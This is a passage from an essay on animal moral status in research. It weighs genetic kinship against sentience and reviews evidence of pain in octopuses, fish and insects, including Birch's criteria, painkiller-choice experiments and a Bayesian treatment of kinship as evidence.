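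Liao's account avoids speciesism, since members of any species could have the genes for moral agency. But Grau thinks Liao makes too much depend on those genes. Grau imagines a daughter, Betsy, who has a genetic disorder caused by her parent's exposure to radiation. She is conscious but permanently incapable of moral agency. Her doctors first report that the genes for moral agency are intact but that other damage stops them from working. Months later, they discover that the tests were mixed up and that Betsy is missing one of these genes. Her feelings, intelligence and prospects haven't changed, but she turns out to lack the feature that would have given her rights on Liao's account. Liao offers the genes as only one sufficient basis for rights, so he could add another that covers Betsy. Grau worries that a basis broad enough to do this might make the genetic one unnecessary.

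Liao's account also has the opposite problem of granting rights too widely. Liao accepts that a cabbage might have rights if scientists integrated the genes for moral agency into it, although he suspects it would no longer be a cabbage. Grau imagines that the modified cabbage is then damaged, so that it will never feel or think anything. On Liao's account, it would keep its rights, just as the brain-damaged infant does, and the passer-by should save it before the turtle, or even a great ape. Liao also allows that a machine could have rights if it had parts that did the same job as the genes. Grau therefore adds a lawnmower that has the right hardware and software but is too badly damaged ever to use them, and it too would have rights.

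These examples are silly, but the point behind them is serious. The genes for moral agency seem valuable because of what they normally produce. If they could never produce it, it is hard to see why a creature's rights should depend on having them. Liao's willingness to accept machine parts in their place suggests the same. Liao (2012) maintains in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status* that none of Grau's objections undermines his view. He might fairly say that any theory that protects all humans will have some strange consequence in unusual cases. Grau prefers to treat being human as one sufficient reason among others for a high moral status, which would give that status to Betsy but not to the cabbage. Liao criticises that position too.

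Even if Liao is right, his theory does not support ranking species by overall genetic similarity. It depends on whether an animal has certain genes, and nobody knows which ones they are. An animal could match us at 99.9% of its DNA and still lack one of them, as Betsy does. The theory also would not place a macaque above a mouse if neither had the full set.

### What the Great Ape Project relied on

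The best-known campaign to give basic rights to our nearest relatives was the Great Ape Project, which began with Cavalieri and Singer's book. In its Declaration on Great Apes, the campaign demanded a right to life, protection of individual liberty and a ban on torture for chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans. *Of Apes and Men*, a commentary on Project Syndicate, presents the campaign's case as an argument from the 1% difference in DNA, although it also mentions the campaigners' claims about self-awareness.

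The book itself relies much more on minds than on genes. In the preface, Cavalieri and Singer write that what should matter is that we are "intelligent beings with a rich and varied social and emotional life". They and the Declaration both mention that the great apes are our closest relatives, but the Declaration justifies including apes on the ground that their mental capacities and emotional life are sufficient. Rachels addresses the genetic argument directly, saying that shared DNA confirms that we are related to chimpanzees, but that their intelligence and their social and emotional lives force the moral conclusion. Genes matter to apes and humans only because they make those lives possible.

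The contributors disagreed about whether kinship matters in itself. Clark is an exception in arguing that it does. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar also emphasizes genetic closeness, but he exaggerates considerably when he claims that apes differ from us only slightly more than other human populations do. Others treat kinship as a proxy, using evolution as evidence about animals' mental lives. The biologist Marc Bekoff, for example, argues that since we readily accept continuity between species in anatomy and physiology, we should expect it in thoughts and feelings too.

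But if minds are what count, it is odd to draw the boundary around a group of species. In their epilogue, Cavalieri and Singer ask whether they risk creating a new form of speciesism, and they answer with an argument about political strategy. Freeing individual slaves in the ancient world did little to change the institution of slavery, they argue, while the Theban general Epaminondas transformed Spartan society in 369 BC by freeing the helots of Messenia all at once. They hoped that admitting whole species of apes would likewise break the barrier for other animals. They call such rigid boundaries "otherwise questionable", so they evidently did not think that an animal's place on the evolutionary tree settled its moral status.

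The article on Project Syndicate argues against rights for apes because they have not mastered anything like human language and show little understanding of what others know. It concludes that having DNA only slightly different from ours does not give apes our self-awareness. The two sides disagree about ape minds, but neither bases its position on the percentage of DNA that apes and humans share.

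### How often people give genes as a reason

In *Should biomedical research with great apes be restricted?*, Aguilera, Perez Gomez and DeGrazia (2021) systematically reviewed the wider debate. They searched seven databases for articles in English, checked two animal ethics journals and followed up references. They found 60 articles, published between 1982 and 2018, on whether to restrict harmful medical research on great apes. Of these, 25 argued for a total ban, 21 for partial restrictions and 14 against restrictions. Two of the researchers then recorded every reason given in the articles and sorted them by type.

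They counted 315 mentions of 110 types of reason. These are some of the reasons that concerned the apes' own moral standing:

| Reason for special protection | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Apes can have complex conscious experiences | 19 |
| Apes have cognitive and behavioural capacities similar to ours | 15 |
| Apes have sophisticated cognitive capacities | 13 |
| Apes and humans have a similar evolutionary origin | 10 |
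| Apes have certain conscious experiences similar to ours | 9 |
| Giving apes less consideration without good reason is speciesist | 7 |
| Apes are genetically very similar to humans | 5 |

Genetic similarity accounted for less than 2% of all mentions, and shared evolutionary origin for about 3%. These figures don't show whether the reasons are good, or whether writers thought similarity matters in itself or only as evidence of something else that matters. Aguilera and colleagues interpreted appeals to similarity as arguments from analogy, in which apes resemble us in relevant ways and so probably have a similar moral standing. Some of the writers who mentioned genes may have meant only that apes are likely to have minds like ours.

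The articles were not an impartial sample of opinion. The researchers found a potential conflict of interest in 84% of those that favoured a total ban and in half of those that opposed restrictions, usually because an author or journal had links to an organisation with a position on animal research. Only two of the 60 articles cited another article in the review to argue with it. Still, advocates for apes had a strong incentive to use whatever arguments they thought would persuade people, and they seldom used genetic similarity.

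### Why close relatives seem to matter more

Many people nevertheless feel that a monkey matters more than a mouse, and a mouse more than a fish, before they have heard any argument about minds. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) studied this feeling in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*. In an online survey, about 3,500 people saw photographs of a wide range of organisms, two at a time. They chose which organism they felt better able to understand emotionally, as a test of empathy, or which they would save if both were in danger of death, as a test of compassion.

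Empathy fell sharply as the time since a species last shared an ancestor with humans increased, and levelled off at a minimum for the most distant organisms. Compassion scores followed much the same pattern, although people's choices were less spontaneous. The researchers attribute this to close relatives having more of the features we respond to in other people. A chimpanzee has hands, forward-facing eyes and a mobile face, while we can read very little in an insect's face.

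The results fit the ranking by ancestry well, but they are not evidence that people value ancestry. The participants were looking at photographs, and may have been reacting to how familiar the faces and bodies looked, which happens to decrease with evolutionary distance. If so, they might respond more favourably to a robot with a friendly face than to an intelligent octopus.

Explaining a feeling by evolution does not automatically discredit it. Evolution probably explains why we fear snakes, and some snakes are dangerous. Clark points out in *The Great Ape Project* that if an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a belief, we would have no reason to trust any of our theories, including the theory of evolution. The same reasoning would also count against our conviction that suffering is bad, since natural selection presumably explains much of our dislike of pain.

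A feeling is good evidence for a claim only if the cause of the feeling is connected with the claim's being true. Fear of snakes arose partly because snakes bite, so it is some evidence that they are dangerous. Empathy with familiar-looking animals may likewise be evidence about their minds, because animals that look and behave like us may also be more likely to have feelings like ours. How reliable that connection is depends on the evidence for each species. But an expressive face seems to have no similar connection with any extra moral importance that belongs to shared DNA. We would probably feel the same pull towards the monkey whether or not its genes had moral importance of their own, so the feeling is very weak evidence that they do.

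## The argument that sentience gives an animal moral status

An alien with a macaque's mind would seem to matter as much as a macaque, whatever its genes. This suggests that moral status depends on what an animal's mind is like. Many philosophers think the important feature is sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If they are right, a mouse that can suffer has moral status for the same reason a macaque does.

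### What sentience is

In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2024) splits the definition of sentience into two parts. The first is conscious experience, in the sense that there is something it is like to smell coffee but not to make red blood cells in your bone marrow. The second is valence, meaning that the experience feels good or bad. A creature that experienced only a faint brightness, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, would be conscious but not sentient in this sense.

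Painkillers show why valence matters. A drug that took away the unpleasantness of pain could be very useful even if the patient could still tell where the injury was, but a drug that only hid the location would be a bad painkiller. Sentience also includes other unpleasant feelings, such as hunger, fear and boredom, so a thirsty monkey in a restraint chair may feel bad even if it is not in pain.

Nociception, the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli, can occur without any feeling. When a surgeon cuts into a fully anaesthetised monkey, nerves in its skin still respond to the blade, but the monkey feels no pain. Conversely, people can be in pain when doctors find no injury. Raja, Carr and colleagues (2020), in *The Revised IASP definition of pain*, therefore warn against inferring pain from activity in sensory neurons alone. Their definition, written for the International Association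 for the Study of Pain, also allows that an animal may be in pain even if it cannot say so.

Sentience differs from wakefulness, since someone having a nightmare is asleep but frightened. Because sentience is a capacity, a mouse in dreamless sleep still has it.

The capacity to feel is also different from intelligence. A pocket calculator does sums faster than any person but feels nothing, and a newborn baby can be in pain long before it learns to do sums. Feeling is different from self-awareness too, since a dog that mistakes its reflection for another dog can still enjoy its dinner. Birch allows that feeling might require some thought or some sense of self, but he doesn't think we can assume this.

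### The argument from Bentham and Singer

In 1789, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, asked what could justify abandoning an animal to a tormentor. He dismissed the number of its legs and the hairiness of its skin, and then reason and speech as well. The question, he wrote, is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?" Peter Singer, in a passage quoted by Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, calls sentience "the only defensible boundary of concern for the interests of others". Their argument goes roughly like this:

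1. A sentient being has interests, including an interest in avoiding pain.
2. Like interests deserve like weight.
3. Two beings can have like interests even if they differ in species or genes.
4. So a mouse's pain counts as much as an equally bad pain in a human.

The first premise is hard to deny, because a pain that feels bad to an animal matters to that animal. The third is plausible for the same reasons that count against basing moral status on genetic similarity. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise, which Singer calls the principle of equal consideration of interests.

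Singer defends this argument in a pamphlet, *The Animal Liberation Movement*, by asking what human equality rests on. People differ in intelligence, strength and moral capacity, so we would have to give up equality if it depended on equal abilities. He takes equality to be a rule about how we should treat people, under which differences in ability are no reason to care less about someone's needs. If a man's low intelligence is no reason to discount his pain, it is hard to see why a mouse's low intelligence should be a reason to discount its pain. A critic can reply that the rule applies only among humans, but then has to explain why.

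Under this principle, if the same operation hurts a mouse less than it would hurt a person, the mouse's pain counts for less only because there is less of it. Whether animals differ in this way is a separate question, which the principle does not settle.

Equal consideration can require different treatment. A macaque needs companions and room to climb, and a mouse needs material for a nest, so giving them identical cages would neglect at least one of them. Equal consideration also does not make killing a mouse as bad as killing a person, who usually has more to lose by dying.

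### Whether sentience is enough, and whether it is required

Sentience is *sufficient* for moral status if every sentient being has that status, and *necessary* if only sentient beings have it. Someone who wants to protect a sentient rat needs to show only that sentience is sufficient. If sentience is also necessary and fruit flies feel nothing, scientists owe the flies nothing for their own sakes.

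Several very different moral theories support the first claim. Utilitarians accept it because they think pleasure and pain are what make outcomes good or bad. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepts it because pleasant and unpleasant experiences are how animals value things. Martha Nussbaum accepts it because sentient animals can feel their efforts being thwarted.

Immanuel Kant would have rejected the argument that sentience gives an animal moral status, because he thought that only rational beings could place us under obligations. On his view, a man who tortures a dog does not wrong the dog but fails in a duty to himself, because cruelty dulls the sympathy that helps him treat people well. Kant still opposed painful experiments done "for the sake of mere speculation" when there was another way to reach the same end, and he told his students how Leibniz had carefully put a worm back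 on its leaf after studying it. But as Birch points out, Kant's reasoning seems to imply that someone with no sympathy to lose could torture a dog and do nothing wrong.

Korsgaard's lecture *Fellow Creatures*, which uses Kant's own ideas to argue for duties to animals, describes a good test of Kant's position. In it, you are about to lose your capacity for reason, but you can decide now whether someone will torture you afterwards. It would be hard to say that the torture won't matter. A Kantian might answer that it matters because the victim used to be a rational person, but that seems to miss the main reason the prospect is frightening, which is that the torture would hurt.

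The claim that sentience is *necessary* is less secure. Some philosophers think that all living things have interests that matter morally. A plant can do well or badly, and Korsgaard admits she is tempted to think that a drooping plant gives us a reason to water it. Birch tests this view with the example of a vet who kills huge numbers of bacteria by giving a dog antibiotics. A vet who wondered how many bacteria it would take to outweigh the dog would be "asking one question too many". Birch concludes that even the smallest interest of a sentient animal outweighs the interests of any number of microbes. If so, bacteria may have moral status, but it never changes what we should do when a sentient animal's interests are at stake.

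Other philosophers appeal to agency, the ability to act in pursuit of goals. In *Agential value*, Delon argues that agency is enough for moral status, even without sentience. A fruit fly looking for food might then matter even if it feels nothing. But a robotic vacuum cleaner also pursues a goal. Birch argues that defenders of this view must either rank agents without sentience below every sentient being or accept that the frustrated goals of enough vacuum cleaners could outweigh an animal's agony. The first option has almost the same practical results as requiring sentience, and the second is very hard to believe.

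Birch imagines a being that is conscious, reasons and has projects it cares about on reflection, but never feels pleasure or distress. He thinks it would be wrong to destroy such a being for no reason, so sentience may not be strictly necessary for moral status. But nobody has found a laboratory animal like this, so the exception makes little difference to brain research.

Relationships with people can't explain why it seems wrong to hurt a laboratory rat that nobody is fond of. If moral status came from such relationships, that rat would have none, even though an identical pet rat would have it. The relationship may well give the pet's owner extra duties.

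### What follows for experiments

Suppose an experiment would cause 50 mice ten units of suffering each, or 500 in total. The experiment has a 3% chance of producing a drug that would spare 10,000 people one unit each, so the expected benefit is 300 units. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure suffering this precisely.

For a utilitarian like Singer, the experiment is wrong because it causes 500 units of harm for an expected benefit of 300. If the chance of success rose to 10%, the expected benefit would be 1,000 units and the experiment could be justified, provided that no less harmful method would work. Someone who gave a mouse's suffering half the weight of a human's would count the harm as 250 units and approve the experiment even at a 3% chance of success.

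In *The Case for Animal Rights*, the philosopher Tom Regan (1985) objects to adding up harms and benefits in this way. He imagines killing his rich, disagreeable Aunt Bea and giving much of her money to a children's hospital. If the children gained enough, utilitarianism would seem to require the murder. Utilitarians can reply that such killings would spread fear, but that doesn't capture the wrong done to Aunt Bea herself. Regan thinks utilitarians treat individuals like cups, counting only the pleasant or unpleasant experiences they contain.

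Regan argues that every "subject of a life" has equal inherent value. A subject of a life is an individual with beliefs, desires, memories, feelings and some sense of its own future, whose life goes well or badly for it. This requires more than sentience, since a very simple animal might feel pain but have no sense of its future. But Regan claims only that being a subject of a life is enough for inherent value, and leaves open whether other things have it too.

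Regan includes laboratory rats among the animals we may not use, however promising the research. "Lab animals are not our tasters; we are not their kings," he writes. He therefore accepts only complete replacement among the Three Rs, because using fewer rats or giving them better pain relief would still treat them as resources.

Korsgaard also opposes animal experiments, but her argument covers all sentient animals. In *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022), she says that whatever is good must be good *for* someone. A new drug may be good for thousands of patients, and the surgery that led to it may be bad for a macaque, but the total is good for nobody. She therefore rejects adding up benefits across individuals to outweigh the harm to the macaque. Her view protects the macaque strongly, but it makes some easy choices harder to explain. If a technician can save either five monkeys or one from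 a fire, most of us think she should save the five, and the obvious reason is that five deaths are worse than one.

Other positions fall between Singer's and Regan's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* describes philosophers who accept that animals matter for their own sakes but give human interests more weight because humans are rational, autonomous and self-conscious. Regan replies that some humans lack these abilities, and we don't think their suffering counts for less. In *A Critique of Regan's Animal Rights Theory*, Mary Anne Warren (1987) agrees that some animals have rights but finds Regan's case for strong, equal rights unpersuasive.

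Another option is to weigh harms and benefits for animals but give people firmer protection. *A direct Kantian duty to animals* defends a theory like this, in which our duty to promote animals' welfare works differently from our duties to rational agents. Current research rules are similar. It is hard to explain, though, why a human baby, who isn't yet rational, should get the firmer protection and a macaque should not. Greater cognitive complexity might justify some grading of status, but it gives little reason to protect the baby more firmly.

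### Too many animals, human bonds and painless killing

Sentience may give an animal moral status, but that doesn't settle how much the animal's interests weigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* compares having moral status to showing up on a radar screen, where how strong the signal is remains a separate question. This distinction helps answer the worry that sentience includes too many animals to be a useful criterion. If mice, fish and perhaps flies all count, a scientist could hardly do anything without harming an animal that counts. Sebo (2022), in *Moral circle explosion*, accepts that our duties grow as we affect more beings that might be sentient.

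We do not have to act on every suggestion that something might be sentient. Birch imagines someone who insists that we soak our hands in orange juice before using antibacterial soap, to anaesthetise the bacteria. We can reasonably ask for evidence before doing this. We may be unable to avoid all harm to animals that are probably sentient, but Korsgaard points out that this does not excuse harm we can avoid.

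Sentience can be the ground of moral status even if our relationships with animals create further duties. A technician who has cared for a monkey for years surely owes it something that she doesn't owe a monkey she has never met. In Korsgaard's example, a vivisectionist calls his former pet cat to the laboratory table by promising it a treat, and the betrayal seems to make the act worse. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka, whose theory the Stanford entry describes, give all sentient animals the same basic rights and then add duties that depend on our relationships with them. They think we owe domesticated animals more because we made them dependent on us. Laboratories breed mice into complete dependence, so this argument may well strengthen the case for protecting them.

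Painless killing is a harder problem because, if suffering is all that matters, a mouse that dies under anaesthetic at the end of an experiment seems to lose nothing. The Stanford entry suggests that a seal may have no interest in its own future, in which case killing it painlessly would not violate such an interest. We can answer that death deprives an animal of the pleasures it would have had. But if the breeder replaces the mouse with another that enjoys life just as much, total pleasure stays the same.

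I think this objection works against the idea that only pleasure and pain can be good or bad for an animal.

 

The problem of painless killing is less damaging to the idea that sentience gives an animal moral status, because what makes an animal count is a different question from what is good for it. Korsgaard thinks an animal's good is to function well, which is more or less the same as its life, so even a painless death takes that good away. Regan also counts an untimely death as a harm. Their view fits better with what we think about babies, who have no plans for the future but plainly lose something by dying.

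Whether painless killing harms an animal matters a great deal for the millions of surplus animals that establishments breed and kill without using. If it does not, the main concerns are how those animals lived and whether their deaths were painless. If it does, killing them may be one of the largest harms in animal research.

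## How sentience is judged in laboratory species, and what kinship adds

If sentience gives an animal moral status, scientists need to know which of their animals are sentient. A mouse or an octopus cannot say that it is in pain, so researchers have to infer its feelings from other evidence. They can look for brain structures like those that human feelings seem to depend on. Related species often inherit such structures from a common ancestor. Researchers can also look for behaviour that would be hard to explain if the animal felt nothing. Kinship with humans matters most when comparing brains, but it can also affect how strongly an animal's behaviour suggests sentience.

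### Comparing brains

Nearly all scientists accept that mammals are sentient. *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021) traces this agreement largely to the neocortex, the part of the human brain with the closest known link to conscious experience. Other mammals' neocortex has the same six layers of cells as ours, although a mouse's is much smoother. Mice and macaques both inherited the neocortex from an ancestor they share with us, which is a reason to think that both can feel.

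Instead of a neocortex with six layers of cells, birds have a structure with six clusters of cells and similar connections. Most scientists doubt that this difference in layout could determine whether an animal can feel. Fish are harder to judge because nothing in their brains closely resembles a neocortex, and a few researchers conclude that fish feel no pain. A 2026 review, *Fish welfare in a changing world*, counters that emotional states in fish involve brain structures with the same evolutionary origin as the mammalian cortex.

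Structures with a shared origin don't always have the same function. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* points out that chimpanzees have the brain areas that humans use to produce and understand speech, but chimpanzees don't talk. Different structures can also serve the same function. Octopuses can see, although their eyes are built very differently from ours. Similar anatomy is therefore evidence that an animal feels, while different anatomy is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

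### The eight criteria

For animals whose brains are very unlike ours, researchers have to rely more on behaviour. Birch, Burn and their colleagues wrote their review at the London School of Economics (LSE) to advise the British government on octopuses, crabs and their relatives. They looked for eight things:

1. The animal has nociceptors, which are nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
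3. Nerve pathways connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or chemicals made by its own body change its response to harm in the way they would if they reduced pain or distress.
5. It weighs harm against reward, for example by putting up with more heat to reach better food.
6. It protects injuries flexibly, by tending or guarding the part of the body that is hurt.
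7. It learns to link harm with a neutral signal, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. When injured, it values painkillers. It might learn to take them, prefer a place where it received them, or put them ahead of food.

Birch and colleagues rated how confident they were that an animal met each criterion. They called the evidence of sentience "very strong" if they had high confidence that it met at least seven criteria, "strong" for five or six, and "substantial" for three or four. A low score often means only that little research has been done. By one count, birds would have scored three based on the research available in 1969.

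No single criterion proves that an animal feels anything. Rats still protect their wounds flexibly after surgeons disconnect the upper parts of their brains, and cats in the same condition can learn simple associations, although most scientists think that such animals are unconscious. *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, a later version of the review by Schnell, Browning and colleagues, therefore gives more weight to kinds of learning that seem to need awareness in people. One example is learning that a signal predicts a shock when there is a gap between the two.

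The total score is also a rough measure because the criteria overlap. Two of them involve painkillers, and a single experiment can count towards several. The evidence for sentience is stronger when an animal meets six criteria in six separate experiments than when it meets most of them in the same experiment.

### Do injured animals choose painkillers?

The eighth criterion is probably the most persuasive, because it tests whether an animal will do something to feel better. In the usual test, developed with rats and mice, researchers injure an animal, then give it a painkiller in one chamber and an inactive injection in another that looks different. Later they let it move freely between the two. Injured rats tend to prefer the chamber where they got the painkiller. Uninjured rats get the same drug for comparison, because some painkillers are pleasant in themselves. If only the injured rats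 come to prefer that chamber, the drug probably relieved something unpleasant.

Francis Colpaert and colleagues found in 2001 that rats with arthritis drank more of a solution containing fentanyl, a strong painkiller, than healthy rats did. The arthritic rats drank less of it when given an anti-inflammatory drug. This pattern is hard to explain as a reflex or a simple taste for opioids.

Most painkiller experiments on fish have tested the drugs' effects rather than whether fish choose them. *Do opioids provide adequate analgesia for surgical coeliotomy in teleost fish?* describes one in which researchers put very salty water on the eyes of zebrafish. The fish changed how they swam, and morphine prevented the change. Naloxone, which blocks opioids, cancelled morphine's effect.

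A sceptic can object that morphine may only make fish sluggish. Opiates probably had a similar effect on crabs. Birch (2017), in *Refining the precautionary framework*, describes experiments from around 1990 in which opiates seemed to relieve pain in two species of crab. Other researchers failed to get the same result in a third species, and suggested that the drugs had temporarily left the crabs unable to move.

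In another result from the fish review, an electric shock made zebrafish larvae less active, and buprenorphine, another opioid, reduced this effect. Sedation is a less likely explanation here, because a drug that only sedated the larvae should have made them move even less. Frightening or restraining a fish can also dull its reaction to an irritant, so a fish that barely reacts is not necessarily unharmed.

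The biologist Lynne Sneddon reported a more direct test in 2012. Zebrafish normally preferred a chamber with plants and gravel to a bare one. After an injection of acid, they moved to the bare chamber if its water contained a painkiller, but fish injected with salt solution did not move there. This is good evidence that the fish wanted relief, although several independent experiments of this kind would be better.

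Researchers disagree about how settled it is that fish feel pain. In 2025, *Advancing Zebrafish (Danio rerio) Welfare Using Immersion Analgesics* concluded that they do. That same year, *Behavioral and neurophysiological effects of electrical stunning on zebrafish larvae* called the extent to which fish perceive and suffer from pain a "still unanswered question". There is more doubt about larvae, because their brains are still developing and researchers have mostly tested only their immediate reactions.

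### Crook's octopuses

In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook published a version of the chamber test for octopuses, using a pygmy species in groups of seven or eight. The tank had a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other, and Crook first recorded which end each octopus preferred. The next day she injected dilute acid into one arm of some octopuses and harmless salt water into an arm of the others. She then confined each animal for 20 minutes in the chamber it had preferred.

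When the octopuses could choose again five or six hours later, those injected with acid avoided that chamber, and those injected with salt water did not. The injections took place outside the chamber, while the octopuses were sedated, so the animals seem to have avoided the place where they had been in a bad state rather than the place where they were injected.

All the octopuses injected with acid also groomed the injection site with their beaks, removing a small patch of skin. Crook gave other octopuses the acid and later injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, before moving them to the chamber they had liked less. They came to prefer that chamber, but octopuses given lidocaine without acid did not. In separate recordings, the acid set off more than half an hour of activity in the nerves leading to the brain, and lidocaine quickly stopped it.

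Schnell and colleagues point out that Crook's experiment lacked an important control, a group that received acid and then salt water instead of lidocaine before moving to the less popular chamber. Without that group, Crook could not rule out that the octopuses chose the second chamber only to avoid the first. Schnell and colleagues think the study convincingly shows that octopuses learned to avoid the place associated with the acid, but they have only medium confidence that the octopuses valued pain relief.

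The 2021 LSE review concluded with high or very high confidence that octopuses met seven criteria for sentience. The newer assessment reduces that number to six, which Schnell and colleagues report in their discussion, although their abstract still says seven. On the original scale, meeting six criteria counts as "strong" rather than "very strong" evidence.

Sceptics also question whether other octopus experiments are evidence of pain. *Designing Brains for Pain* discusses blinded octopuses that learned by touch to reject an object paired with a mild electric shock. After surgeons removed the upper part of their brains, the octopuses kept accepting the object despite the shocks. This shows that the learning depends on that part of the brain, but not that the animals feel pain there, because the operation may have removed their ability to form or use the memory.

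### What experiments on flies have found

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) applied the eight criteria to six orders of insects (an order is a large group of related species, such as the primates or the rodents). Adult flies and cockroaches met six criteria, and adult bees, wasps and ants met four. The flies met the four criteria that concern the nervous system, and they also weighed harm against reward and learned to avoid harm. The review covered more than 300 studies, and no adult insect convincingly failed any of the criteria, according to *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?* (Crump, Gibbons and colleagues, 2023).

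Two observations that sceptics cite against insect pain are weak evidence. Some insects keep walking on an injured foot, but soldiers sometimes fight on with serious wounds too. In one experiment, injured honeybees drank no more morphine than healthy ones, but insects have no opioid receptors for morphine to act on. The experimenters also offered morphine and ordinary food at the same time, which would have made it hard for the bees to learn which one brought relief.

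The best recent study of how adult flies detect harm is by Jones, Sustar and colleagues (2025), in *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*. They genetically altered fruit flies so that red light would switch on particular sensory neurons, testing one type at a time. Only one type, in the abdomen, made the flies both flee immediately and keep avoiding the lit area, which they did for at least 30 seconds after the light went off. The same neurons responded to a probe heated to 40°C but not consistently to one at room temperature.

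Jones and colleagues then used detailed maps of the fly's nervous system to trace where the signals went. Nearly half of these neurons' connections were to cells that lead to the brain, compared with less than 30% for neurons that detect touch or leg position. Some of these cells triggered a quick escape. Another group produced lasting avoidance and connected to regions involved in learning from bad experiences.

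They also repeated the stimulation in headless flies, which no longer walked or jumped away but kicked and groomed their abdomens in the right place. So an insect may tend an injury without any help from its brain. The same is true of rats to some extent, and nobody thinks this shows that an intact rat feels nothing. But grooming an injury is weak evidence of sentience unless the behaviour depends on the brain. The behaviour does depend on the brain in bumblebees, according to *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, so bees meet a fifth criterion.

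Other researchers have looked for longer-lasting states that resemble moods. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026) watched flies in an open arena, a common test of anxiety in rodents. The flies generally kept closer to the walls after unpleasant conditions and ventured out more after pleasant ones.

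Another 2026 article, *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, describes flies that received heat or shocks they could not control. The flies gradually slowed down and stopped trying to escape, and this continued after the stress ended. In a different experiment, long periods of vibration made flies walk less, court less and respond less to sugar. They still moved towards light as usual, so they were not just exhausted. Their brains contained less serotonin and dopamine, and antidepressants reversed the changes.

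These results make it harder to argue that flies act only by reflex. But feeling isn't always needed to explain a lasting change in behaviour. Boivin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A positive feedback loop between sensory and octopaminergic neurons underlies nociceptive plasticity*, repeatedly stimulated the nociceptors of fly larvae and found that the larvae then rolled away more readily. At least part of the change was in the sensory neurons themselves. Burnt human skin also becomes more sensitive through changes that begin outside the brain.

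The largest gap in the evidence is whether injured insects and crustaceans choose painkillers. A 2023 review, *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, found no evidence that any of them do. An experiment like Crook's, but on injured flies, with the control she left out and a drug that works in insects, would tell us more about whether flies feel pain than further evidence that they can detect harm.

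### How much kinship should count

Close relatives of humans are more likely than distant ones to have brains that work like ours. This makes kinship useful evidence of sentience, even though it does not give an animal moral status by itself. Bayes's rule shows how to combine this kind of evidence with the results of experiments:

```
new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio
```

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a result is if the animal is sentient than if it isn't. A result that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability that the animal is sentient.

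Suppose a biologist knows only where two newly discovered animals, a rodent and a mollusc, belong on the evolutionary tree. She gives the rodent a 90% chance of being sentient (odds of 9 to 1) and the mollusc a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9). Both animals then pass the same three tests, to which she assigns likelihood ratios of 3, 4 and 10. These numbers are invented.

| Evidence so far | Rodent | Mollusc | Difference |
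|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship only | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| Tends its wounds flexibly (ratio 3) | 96% | 25% | 71 points |
| Weighs harm against reward (ratio 4) | 99% | 57% | 42 points |
| Chooses a painkiller only when injured (ratio 10) | 99.9% | 93% | 7 points |

Together, the tests multiply each animal's odds of being sentient by 120. The mollusc's odds rise from 1:9 to about 13:1, a probability of 93%. Kinship is still evidence, since the rodent's odds remain 81 times the mollusc's. But it matters much less for deciding how to treat the animals, because both are now very likely to be sentient.

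Failing a test lowers the probability that an animal is sentient. Suppose the mollusc reaches 57% and then shows no interest in the painkiller. If 80% of sentient animals would pass the test and only 8% of other animals would, its probability of sentience falls to about 22%. A failure is strong evidence only if sentient animals would usually pass. The honeybees' lack of interest in morphine should hardly change the probability that they are sentient, because even a sentient bee would probably have failed that test.

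The calculation also assumes that each test provides new evidence. If the painkiller test only shows again that the mollusc can weigh harm against reward, the probability that it is sentient should stay at 57%.

Kinship can also affect how strongly a test result supports sentience. A mouse that tends a wound probably does so through a mechanism similar to ours, but a fly might do it through a completely different one. A biologist might therefore give the same result a ratio of 10 for the mouse and only 2 for the fly. As researchers learn how the fly's behaviour works, they can replace this guess with better evidence.

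### Where the octopus misleads the proxy

Kinship is a poor guide to sentience when similar abilities evolve separately. The octopus and the oyster, both molluscs, are exactly as closely related to us as the fruit fly is, so someone who judged only by kinship would have to give all three the same chance of being sentient.

But their nervous systems are very different. Schnell and colleagues describe a part of the octopus brain, the vertical lobe, that works somewhat like the mammalian hippocampus, which is important for memory. Octopuses and mammals seem to have independently evolved similar networks for learning. Surgical damage to the vertical lobe makes an octopus worse at long-term learning, but the animal can still do other things it needs to survive.

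Kinship with octopuses can also be a misleading guide to sentience. The nautilus, a shelled relative, has fewer neurons and no vertical lobe. Researchers have found some evidence that it can learn, but they have hardly studied it for signs of pain. There is only one criterion that Schnell and colleagues are confident it meets. This may reflect a real difference between the animals or a lack of research, and we cannot tell which from the family tree alone.

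### Birch's precautionary rule

A more practical use of kinship between animals is to extend a finding from one species to another that nobody has tested. In 2017 Jonathan Birch proposed that the law should protect a whole order of animals if a sound experiment finds, with a statistically significant result, at least one credible sign of sentience in one species of that order. For Birch, a credible sign must show that the animal combines information about harm with other information to make flexible decisions, so having nociceptors is not enough.

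After the fish biologist Culum Brown suggested going further, Birch added a second step. If two orders show credible signs of sentience, and evolutionary methods suggest that a third order probably inherited sentience from the same ancestor, the law should also protect the third. His example pairs the order of carp and zebrafish with the order of salmon and trout. If both are sentient, and sentience probably did not evolve separately in each, their common ancestor was probably sentient. That gives a reason to protect all of its descendants, which include most bony fish.

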